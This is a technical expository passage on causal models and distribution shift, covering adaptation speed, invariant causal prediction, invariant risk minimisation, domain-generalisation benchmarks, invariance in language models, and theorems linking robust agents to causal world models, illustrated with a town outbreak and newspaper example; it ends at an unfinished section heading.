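When the intervention is on the cause, Le Priol and colleagues prove that

δ_reversed ≥ K · δ_causal

In terms of scores, Bayes' rule adds each cause's score to every row of P(x|y), so a change in P(x) shifts all K rows by the same amount. The reversed model has to make that shift K times, along with any change in P(y). In the vaccination example, the log-odds of an outbreak fall by 2.2 in weeks with and without a report. The squared distance is 2.41 for the causal model and 5.98 for the reversed model.

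Their intervention on the effect replaces P(y|x) with a single distribution P*(y), so that Y no longer depends on X. The difference between the distances is then

δ_causal − δ_reversed = (K − 1)( ‖s*_Y − c‖² − R² )

where s*_Y holds the new scores for Y. The vector c (unrelated to the learning-rate constant) and the radius R depend only on the old distribution. The causal model starts closer only if the new scores lie within R of c. For the outbreak table R is zero, so the causal model never starts closer. At best it ties.

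Applying their formulas to three changes in the town gives the following distances.

| Change | Parts that change, causal / reversed | δ causal | δ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination cuts P(X=1) from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 / 2 | 2.41 | 5.98 |
| New editor covers half of outbreaks instead of nine in ten | 1 / 2 | 2.41 | 1.83 |
| Paper reports fever in four issues out of five, whatever the facts | 1 / 2 | 6.75 | 5.79 |

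The new editor example is hard to explain by counting parameters. The causal model still has one number to change and the reversed model has three, but the reversed model's changes are smaller and add up to a shorter distance. When the newspaper stops responding to the facts, both models move the same distance to remove the link between outbreaks and reports. The reversed model then adjusts the overall rate of reports once, in P(y), while the causal model has to adjust it in both rows of P(y|x).

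### What the simulations found

These distances come from upper bounds, and actual learning could differ. Le Priol and colleagues tested this with K = 20, drawing 100 reference distributions from each of two priors. Under the dense prior, every distribution for P(x), and for each row of P(y|x), was equally likely. Under the sparse prior, each row put most of its probability on a few values of Y. The models saw one new example at a time, and the researchers tuned the learning rates for performance after 100 examples. Across these runs, a shorter initial distance went with faster adaptation.

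| | Intervention on the cause | Intervention on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense prior | Causal model clearly faster | Reversed model faster |
| Sparse prior | Causal model slightly faster | No consistent winner |

Under the dense prior, the causal model's advantage on one kind of intervention was larger than its disadvantage on the other, so it still adapted fastest on average over five interventions of each kind. Under the sparse prior, interventions on the effect produced errors about ten times as large as interventions on the cause, and averaging the two kinds hid the causal model's small advantage.

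The dense results also deserve less weight because the dense prior gives a clue to which variable is the cause. P(y) averages over the values of the cause, so under this prior it tends to be flatter than P(x). With only ten values per variable, a rule that calls the flatter variable the effect is wrong about once in a thousand cases, using no data from a changed distribution. Bengio and colleagues used the dense prior. The sparse prior removes the clue, and the causal model's advantage shrinks under it.

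Le Priol and colleagues also changed a single row of P(y|x), much as the new editor did. The causal model then had to change 20 scores and the reversed model 420, but the causal model did not adapt significantly faster. With normally distributed variables, it adapted slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after interventions on the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) describes another kind of tie. If both models store the distribution of a sensitive attribute separately and only that distribution changes, their parameters have to move the same distance.

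### Counting changed mechanisms

None of this refutes sparse mechanism shift, which is a hypothesis about how many mechanisms change. The speed of learning is an unreliable measure of that number, and Perry and colleagues count the changes directly. They prove that if X causes Y and either P(x) or P(y|x) changes, then both P(y) and P(x|y) change. So when only one true mechanism has changed, the causal direction has one changed part and the reverse direction has two. Counting changes therefore identifies the causal direction in every row of the table above, whereas distance favours the causal model only after the vaccination campaign.

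The proof rules out coincidences. For example, if the newspaper began deciding by a coin toss whether to report fever, P(Y=1) would stay at 0.5 and only P(x|y) would change in the reversed model. Both models would then have one changed part.

With more variables, Perry and colleagues choose the graph with the fewest changed mechanisms, counted across all pairs of environments. Comparing pairs matters because every mechanism may change over a long enough period. Ten years of news might show changes in disease, staffing and readers' habits, while two successive months might differ in only one of them. However, the method has to detect these changes from finite samples, and it assumes that no hidden common causes operate within an environment.

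Another alternative measures how badly each model does before it adapts. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* by Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022) describes a case where P(x) has a complicated hidden structure. The correct model is slow to relearn that structure, so the speed test picks the wrong direction. Li and colleagues instead compare how much the loss rises for P(y|x) and for P(x|y) when the data change. In one experiment, this method found the right direction every time after 3 iterations, compared with 33 for the speed test.

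Their score assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same, and it has a bias that depends on how the randomness of X and Y changes. In the vaccination example, the score is exactly zero because neither loss rises. Before the campaign, both conditionals amount to the rule that the newspaper is right nine times out of ten, and that remains true overall afterwards. Comparing the old and new conditional probabilities directly would still reveal the difference.

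### More than two variables

Experiments with larger graphs support modularity more than causal direction. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) worked with 10 or 20 variables and gave each variable its own small neural network. In the "monolithic" models, each network used all the other variables as inputs. In the structured models, it used only the variable's causes, only its effects, or both. Another version learned the causal graph from data.

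The structured models adapted much faster than the monolithic ones. The causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured models, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having few inputs. The monolithic models altered most of their networks after a single intervention, and with few new examples they overfitted after one update. The causal models altered mainly the network for the variable that had changed.

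Causal direction mattered more before any adaptation. Models that used both causes and effects had the best average predictions, because effects are informative when nothing disturbs them. But these models could fail badly when predicting the causes of a variable after an intervention on it, because they still used the variable as evidence about its causes when it no longer depended on them.

Scherrer and colleagues also measured how badly each network fitted the new data and gave larger updates to those with the worst fit. This sped up adaptation when new examples were scarce. The method requires no prior knowledge of which mechanism changed, but the model must already be divided into the right pieces.

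### Why large language models are a further step away

All these comparisons give the learner the variables in advance. Bengio and colleagues tested one case without them, in which the learner saw two numbers produced by rotating the true X and Y through an unknown angle. Their method recovered the angle, which was the only unknown in the transformation. Recovering variables such as outbreaks, editors and newspapers from text is a much larger problem.

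The bound used by Le Priol and colleagues requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Both their analysis and the zero-gradient result also give each mechanism its own parameters. A large language model shares its weights across predictions, so training on new text about one changed mechanism can also alter predictions about unchanged ones.

Updates do spread in this way. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model was more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. The effect was much weaker for unrelated subjects such as countries and jobs. It was also predictable, occurring mainly when the model had originally given the key word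 a probability below about one in a thousand. They reduced the unwanted spread by 50% to 95%, without using a causal graph, by rewriting the training text or discarding the largest parameter updates.

Updating only a few parameters can also work without a causal model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that new text activated unusually strongly compared with the original training data. After the model learned new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. These results support sparse updates, but the slots need not correspond to causal mechanisms.

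A standard language model learns a factorisation that follows the order of the words, which may differ from the order of causes. For example, an article may mention the report before the outbreak that led to it. A sequence of D tokens has D! possible orders of prediction, and *The Factorization Curse* (2024) shows that a model can be optimal for the order used in training and do poorly on another. As a result, a model trained on a fact in one direction may fail to retrieve it in the other. Training objectives that work in both directions reduce the problem, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence that they produce a single shared representation of the fact. Its measurements were more consistent with two separate entries, so a single change in the world could require corrections in two places.

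## Predicting only from relations that stay the same

Correcting a model takes new data, and conditions may change after a model is deployed before anyone has collected any. Another approach is to predict only from relations that do not change. An invariant predictor has the same relation to the outcome in every environment considered. One place to look for such predictors is among the direct causes of the outcome, Y. According to causal theory, the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same however much the rest of the system changes, as long as nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces Y.

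### What an invariant predictor gains and loses

Suppose X₁ is the number of infections in a town, Y is the number of hospital admissions, and X₂ is the local newspaper's figure for admissions. All three are departures from an average, in convenient units:

Y = X₁ + n
X₂ = Y + e

Infections cause admissions, and admissions cause the newspaper's figure. X₁ and the noise n each have variance 1, and the newspaper's error e has variance s². All three are independent.

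The best linear predictor of Y from both features gives X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + s²) and X₁ the remainder. With a careful newspaper, s² = 0.25, that is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. Its error on any case is −0.2n + 0.8e, so if the newspaper's accuracy later changes, its mean squared error is

0.04 + 0.64s²

A predictor that uses X₁ alone misses only n, so its error is always 1.

| Newspaper's error variance, s² | Both features, weights from s² = 0.25 | X₁ alone | Both features, weights refitted |
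|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1 | 0.80 |

The full predictor does better than the invariant predictor until s² reaches 1.5, six times its value in training, and does worse beyond that. For a model that keeps learning, the last column is the relevant one. With weights refitted to the new environment, using both features does better at every level of noise. So the invariant predictor is the better choice only when the shift is large and the model has not yet been retrained.

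### The worst-case guarantee

Causal predictors do have a guarantee, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write as

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ ℓ(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

Here Q ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features to arbitrary values. The causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error across these distributions.

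The town shows why. A predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has mean squared error

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² Var(X₁) + (1 − w₂)² + w₂² s²

If s² can grow without limit, any nonzero weight on X₂ makes the worst case infinite, so w₂ must be 0 and the prediction can use only X₁. If the variance of infections can also grow without limit, w₁ must be 1.

The guarantee assumes that the features include all the direct causes of Y, that the mechanism of Y stays the same, and that the new environment comes from interventions on the features. It concerns the worst environment in a very large set, so another predictor may do better under a mild shift. It also does not establish whether a robust system must have learned a causal model.

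### Invariant causal prediction

In the example we already knew that infections were the cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a way to find causes from data grouped by environment. In its linear form, their method assumes that some set of features S* satisfies

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

in every environment e. The coefficients γ* are zero outside S*, and the noise εᵉ is independent of the features in S* and has the same distribution everywhere. The direct causes of Y meet this condition as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

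Invariant causal prediction tests every possible set of features to see whether the regression coefficients and the size of the errors are the same in all environments. It returns only the features that belong to every set that passed.

Suppose town A has the values above, with s² = 0.25, while in town B infections have variance 2 and the newspaper is less careful, with s² = 1. With plenty of data, the four tests give the following results.

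| Features used | Weights in A | Weights in B | Error in A | Error in B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 3 | No |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.75 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

Only X₁ passes, so the method returns it. Of the three sets that use any features, X₁ has the largest error in town A, but accuracy doesn't affect the choice.

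If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then the returned set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is that whenever S* passes its test, the features common to all the passing sets must lie inside S*, and S* fails the test with probability at most α. The investigator does not need to know which variables the interventions affected.

The method may return no features. If towns A and B differed only in the newspaper's accuracy, admissions would have the same distribution in both. The set with no features would then pass the test, as would the set containing only X₁. These sets share no features, so the method would return none. With a single environment, it never identifies a cause, however much data there is. The number of sets to test also doubles with each added feature, so 20 features require about a million tests.

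### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of features makes sense for a hospital's records but not for pixels or word fragments, where no single input is a plausible cause. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore turned the search into a training objective. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that transforms the input and a classifier w that makes the prediction from it. Training solves

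minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The first part calls for accuracy. The constraint requires a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once.

This is hard to optimise because each constraint contains another minimisation. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the whole prediction and multiplies it by a dummy number w fixed at 1:

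minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

If the gradient is not zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the predictor is not optimal there. The number λ sets the weight of the gradient penalty relative to accuracy.

In the example, the predictor 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ has a gradient of 1.28s² − 0.32. This is zero at s² = 0.25, where the weights were fitted, and 0.96 at s² = 1, which gives a penalty of about 0.92. If two environments differ only in s², the only linear predictors with no penalty in both are X₁ and a constant zero, and X₁ has the smaller error. Invariant risk minimisation thus finds the cause in a case where invariant causal prediction returns nothing. Invariant causal prediction is designed to avoid false claims about causes, while invariant risk minimisation only has to find a useful predictor. Arjovsky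 and colleagues also allow the amount of noise in Y to vary between environments, which invariant causal prediction does not.

Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments before invariance in training implies invariance elsewhere, where d is the dimension of the inputs and r is the rank of the representation. For d = 100 and r = 10, that is more than 100 environments. In practice, they often found two enough. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include all language models.

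They also built Colored MNIST, a test in which ordinary training should fail. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A model that relies on colour is therefore more accurate than one that relies on shape during training, but much less accurate in the test.

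### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the best-known early comparison, tested nine methods on images under identical conditions. Both researchers had helped to invent invariant risk minimisation. They trained 45,900 networks on their testbed, DomainBed, which contained seven datasets. The baseline was ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the pooled data from all the environments.

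| How they chose the settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Average of seven datasets, ERM | Average of seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation had a clear advantage only when they tuned it on the test environment, which is impossible when the test data lie in the future. Larger networks and careful tuning partly explain ERM's strong results.

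The pattern seen on DomainBed, now an old benchmark, has persisted. On WILDS, a collection of harder, more realistic shifts, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most current methods perform about as well as ERM, although its own causally motivated method outperformed ERM on almost all the datasets it tested.

These comparisons test algorithms that try to discover stable features, so a failure could mean that the algorithm found the wrong ones. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causal features themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, all with tabular data about people or institutions. Each task had separate environments, which they call domains. In the diabetes task, the causal features included education and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set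 added features such as obesity and diet, which may be causes of diabetes, effects of it or both. They classified high blood pressure as an effect.

In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models using arguably causal features came next, and those using only strictly causal features came last. The causal models' accuracy also dropped at least as much between domains as that of the full models, except in predicting hospital deaths, where it dropped less because they predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone. In all five tasks that had features that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

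Eight tasks had enough domains to run causal learning algorithms, including invariant risk minimisation. None of these algorithms improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt report its results.

### Why the causal features lost

Some features may have been mislabelled as causal or non-causal. Nastl and Hardt tested this by dropping causal features one at a time, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions came from a task that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain, but that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer. So single mislabelled features do not explain the result.

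Missing causes are a more serious problem, because the guarantee assumes that no direct cause is missing. For two of the intensive-care tasks, the researchers labelled only 5 of 7,491 features as clearly causal, and no hospital records everything that affects survival. Suppose a more severe strain in the town adds 2 to admissions at every level of infection, and neither feature records the strain. The error of X₁ alone rises from 1 to 5. The full predictor's error rises only from 0.20 to 0.36, because the newspaper's figure reflects the extra admissions. X₁ is now the better choice only if the newspaper's error variance exceeds 7.5, instead of 1.5.

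Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give a general version of this explanation. A hidden variable U influences both the features and the outcome Y, and its distribution differs between environments, so the relation between the observed features and Y changes even though every mechanism stays the same. In their simulation, Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data predicts that Y falls as X rises. Models trained with invariant risk minimisation made a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, to the regression corrected the direction, and adding a feature that carried information about U improved the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues prove that good prediction under such shifts requires relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones. This result fits what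 Nastl and Hardt found, and means that discarding a non-causal feature can remove the only available information about an unobserved cause.

The size of the shift also matters. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory, and their own simulations confirm that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. Their 16 tasks involve ordinary differences between groups, places and institutions, which may correspond to the upper rows of the first table. They mention two medical problems where other research suggests that causal methods do help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of computer system.

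A worst-case guarantee should also be tested on worst-case performance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a method that separates causal from domain-specific mechanisms. On real datasets, its average accuracy was only competitive, but it had the best accuracy in the worst domain. This is some evidence that invariance protects against bad outcomes, but it does not support the claim tested on the 16 tasks, that causal features usually generalise better.

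Whether invariance should help depends on the type of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) finds no clear winner between the two methods under covariate shift, when the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation does better when the data contain hidden common causes or effects of the outcome. In most of DomainBed's datasets, the link between image and label probably stays the same, so invariant risk minimisation may have had little chance to do better there.

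### When training finds the wrong invariance

Even where a useful invariant relation exists, training may miss it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical linear version of IRM can fail on very simple problems close to those that motivated it, and then generalise worse than ERM. The dummy number w tests only whether rescaling the predictions would help, a much weaker condition than the original constraint.

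Other methods match the distribution of the representation across environments, usually within each class of outcome. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, constructed a case where this succeeds perfectly and the classifier still fails. The label is 1 when a hidden quantity c is at least zero. The model observes x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is 1 in the first environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the test. They chose the range of c in each environment so that x₁ has exactly the same distribution within each class in both training environments:

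| | Range of x₁, label 0 | Range of x₁, label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both training environments | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test environment | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

A threshold of 1.5 on x₁ classifies every training example correctly. In the test it gets only a quarter of the positive cases right, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and is always right, but a method that matches distributions would reject it because c is distributed differently in the two training environments. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that, in their general model, the causal features cannot be identified even from data that include interventions on the domain.

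Such mistakes are hard to detect with few environments. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) distinguish sufficient conditions for generalisation from necessary ones. Most methods aim for a sufficient condition, such as a fully invariant representation, but nobody can verify that condition from a few environments. In trying to meet it, these methods may discard information about the causal features and so violate a necessary condition. Ensembles of separately trained models tend to preserve that information, which Vuong and colleagues offer as a reason why ensembles have beaten ERM by a wide margin when invariance methods have not.

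### Invariance in language models

None of the comparisons so far involved a language model. Adapting the method to one is simple in principle. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) treats the main body of the model as the representation Φ and the output layers that predict words as the classifier w. But text does not come divided into suitable environments, and splitting it at random makes the environments all alike. Peters and colleagues allow a split by any variable that the outcome does not influence, such as something that happened earlier, but a split by a consequence of the outcome can destroy the invariance. Dividing news articles by date may therefore be safe where dividing them by popularity is not.

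The most direct test is in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where the task is to find a direction in a language model's activations that indicates a concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. A direction learned from blunt requests may fail on requests disguised as role-play. The researchers treated the two styles as environments and made style a strong clue to harmfulness in training, then weakened, removed or reversed that link in the tests. They ran similar tests for toxic statements about different groups and for singular and plural subjects, using four models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

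Invariant risk minimisation and two related methods each produced a single direction meant to work everywhere. The method that Karlekar and colleagues propose, CARE, learns a shared direction w₀ and a correction w_z for each environment z, at right angles to it. For activations h, the score is

w₀ · h + w_z · h + b

and a user who does not know the environment can leave out the second term. CARE identified the concepts more accurately under these shifts than ordinary training or the invariance methods. The shared direction also carried over to environments and datasets absent from training. So looking for something stable was useful, but insisting on a single invariant direction discarded information that the models encoded differently in each context. That agrees with what Reddy and colleagues concluded about tables of data. The experiments read information out of finished models, and they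 leave open whether invariance would help a model keep its knowledge up to date.

Researchers can also construct environments. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) do this by grouping problems that share the same logical structure, then using them to train one model to imitate another's reasoning. During LoRA training, they mask individual dimensions of the gradient so that the model learns what the problems in a group have in common. This suits mathematics and logic, where the experimenter knows what should stay the same, whereas working that out is the main difficulty for news or customer requests.

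*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes having the model itself identify what is invariant. The model would answer the same question in several contexts and then be prompted to find what its answers have in common. Developers could fine-tune it on the result. As with invariant causal prediction, comparing too many environments may leave almost nothing in common. The contexts are also not independent, so comparing them can reveal the effect of a question's wording but not an error that runs through the whole training corpus. A model that learned last year's facts would probably repeat them in every context, so an outdated answer could pass for an invariant one. The paper suggests drawing some of the environments from other models, retrieved documents or experiments on the world.

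## Does robustness require a causal model?

In the 16 tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, models using every available feature did better in new environments than models restricted to features that cause the outcome. This does not contradict a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which says that an agent must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data if it makes close to the best possible decision after every shift in a very large set of distribution shifts. That standard of robustness is much stricter than the one in Nastl and Hardt's comparison. The theorem also concerns what an agent has learned, not which features it takes as inputs.

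Earlier theory established what causal knowledge a learner needs if its only assumptions about the world are causal. Neural networks have many other inductive biases, which might have been enough for robustness without any causal knowledge. The theorem therefore makes no assumption about an agent's architecture or training.

### From decisions to a causal model

The environment is a set of variables C with causal mechanisms connecting them. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision D and receives a utility U, which depends on D and on the environment. Its policy π gives the probability of each decision in light of what it has observed. The agent's regret δ is how far its expected utility falls short of that of the best policy, π*:

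δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U]

The shifts are local interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value, regardless of the values of other variables. Examples include setting X to 1 or, if X is binary, swapping its two values. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability p₁, another with probability p₂ and so on. Richens and Everitt chose this family because it can be defined without knowing the causal graph. A more general change, such as making X depend on Y, would create a loop if Y already depended on X.

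Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions, π_σ the agent's policy after shift σ, and Anc(U) the set of variables that influence the utility directly or indirectly. The first theorem is that the optimal policies determine the causal graph G and the distribution P over those variables:

{π*_σ : σ ∈ Σ} determines G and P over Anc(U)

The second theorem covers agents that fall slightly short. If every π_σ has regret of at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model P′ with

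|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may leave out weak causal links. The third theorem runs in the opposite direction. A causal model whose conditional probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε. It also works for any other utility that depends on the same variables, so an agent could reuse the model for new tasks.

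The first two theorems hold for almost all environments, meaning that randomly drawn environment parameters would produce an exception with probability zero. In one exception, X affects only the variance of Y and the utility is D + Y. Changing X then never changes the best decision, so the agent's policies contain no information about X.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether X is 0 or 1. Call the unknown probability that X = 1 p. An intervention sets X = 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so the probability that X = 1 becomes

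q + (1 − q)p

An optimal agent guesses 0 while the probability of 1, q + (1 − q)p, is below a half, and guesses 1 once it is above. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches at q = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.5, so we can infer that p = 1/3 without the agent having to state it.

An agent with higher regret gives a less precise estimate of p. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.175 and q = 0.325, because choosing the less likely outcome adds little regret when the two are almost equally likely. An observer who assumed it was optimal would infer a value of p between 0.26 and 0.39.

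The same method can find the direction of an arrow. In the town with the fever, the probability of an outbreak, P(X = 1), is 0.1 after the vaccination campaign. An agent earns 1 if it correctly guesses whether the newspaper will report fever (Y = 1).

| Intervention on outbreaks | Mixed with, at probability q | Agent switches at | What the switch reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent them | Inserting a report | q = 0.44 | P(Y=1) is 0.1 without an outbreak |
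| Cause one | Suppressing the report | q = 0.44 | P(Y=1) is 0.9 with an outbreak |
| None | Inserting a report | q = 0.39 | P(Y=1) is 0.18 overall |

Forcing an outbreak changes the chance of a report, so outbreaks cause reports. The last row then gives the frequency of outbreaks, p, since 0.18 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) only if p = 0.1. The agent isn't rewarded for knowing about outbreaks, but its choices reveal how common they are and how they affect reports.

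An agent that wrongly believed reports cause outbreaks would expect a forced outbreak to leave the chance of a report at 0.18. It would therefore guess that there would be no report, and would be right 10% of the time instead of 90%.

### What the theorems assume

The agent receives a description of each shift, which Richens and Everitt point out makes its task easier. An agent that could cope without the description could ignore it when given one. Any knowledge the agent needs when it has the description is therefore also needed when it doesn't.

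A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorems perceives the intervention directly. The proof still holds, but the objection matters for an agent that discovers changes by collecting new data. In that case, as Richens and Everitt explain, the theorems imply only that the original data and the data from the shifted environments together determine the causal model. A forecaster that counted the newspaper's reports again after every change would eventually have low regret, even if it hadn't known beforehand how outbreaks affect reports. For the same reason, if developers retrain a language model after a change, the theorems imply little about what the model knew before it.

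The requirement is much harder to meet when no new data are available. The outbreak table is consistent with either causal direction, so no algorithm could learn from it alone how to respond to every shift. Adapting well therefore involves causal discovery, which is limited by what observation can reveal.

The theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines the agent's utility. Classifying a review satisfies this condition, but giving advice that changes what a user does next may not. The theorems further assume that no single decision is best in every state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could be robust by always making that decision.

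The most demanding assumption is the size of Σ, which contains every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including variables the agent cannot observe. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge risks there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who only dealt with changes in the patients' ages could manage with less knowledge.

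### What follows for a language model

A language model that handles misspellings, paraphrases and a few new topics has passed only a few tests from this enormous set. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Their theorems do not specify which parts of the graph a given set of tests would reveal. Many changes in text also fall outside the theorems, because they are not interventions on the existing variables.

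Stable accuracy is even weaker evidence of a causal model. The predictor of hospital admissions that used only infections was equally accurate however careless the newspaper became, but it contained no information about the newspaper. It also had a large regret whenever the newspaper was reliable, because it ignored a useful source. The theorems cover agents that use the newspaper when it is accurate and discount it when it is not.

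Even if an agent met every condition, the result would concern what information the agent has and leave open how it stores that information. The Alignment Forum post argues that "world model" is a misleading name for what the method recovers, since an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use one internally. It compares this to a classic result in decision theory, which derives a utility function from someone's bets without implying that the person calculates with one. If an agent were a huge table listing the best guess for each shift, an observer could extract a correct causal graph from it, even though no part of the table corresponded to the newspaper's mechanism. If the newspaper then changed its habits for good, a huge number of entries would need correcting. The case for causal models in non-stationary learning depends on separate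 mechanisms that can change one at a time, and the theorems do not establish that robust agents have them.

They also do not imply that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn one, but that incentive does not help if the training data fit more than one causal structure.

### Many goals in an unchanging world

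Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the variety of shifts with a variety of goals. Their agent observes the whole state s of an environment and chooses an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities make up the environment's world model in their sense, which is a stricter one than having an internal map of the current state. The agent pursues goals that may require up to n steps in order, and on each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

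|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. For example, an observer could offer the agent a choice between "this action will lead to s′ at most k times in n attempts" and "it will do so more than k times", and vary k.

If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent on goals of up to 51 steps, its behavior determines a transition probability of P = 0.5 to within about 0.11. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent gives roughly the same precision if its goals run to 501 steps, so even poor performance on long tasks is informative. But Richens and colleagues prove that optimal agents whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned a world model.

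However, this environment never changes. The theorem shows that an agent able to pursue many goals in last year's world must have learned how that world worked, but that knowledge could now be out of date.

### Average performance and partial views

All these results require good performance on every shift or goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance over a specified family of tests, and allows agents that choose at random. The proof treats predictions as bets between two options. If one option wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one a fraction w of the time has a success rate 0.75w below the best possible, in relative terms. An agent that loses only 7.5% can therefore pick the worse option at most a tenth of the time. When the odds are 51 to 49, an agent can always pick the worse option and still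 lose less than 7.5%, so bets that are close to even provide no evidence of what the agent knows.

Nayebi shows that, with enough decisive tests, an agent must distinguish situations that have different futures to keep its average regret low, even if it sees only part of the state. Nayebi also shows that tests in separate blocks favour modular information, and that a mixture of regimes favours an internal record of the current regime. Both properties would help a model that has to revise one mechanism at a time. But they depend on the choice of tests, because an agent need not draw a distinction that no test rewards.

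Nayebi's result also limits which causal knowledge an observer can recover. In a fully observed environment, the agent's choices approximately determine what would happen if it took each action. They do not generally determine what would have happened on a particular past occasion if it had acted differently, and they do not always identify causal relations between variables in the same state. For example, if the state consisted of this week's outbreaks and this week's reports, the probabilities of next week's state might not show which of the two caused the other.

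### When nobody announces the shift

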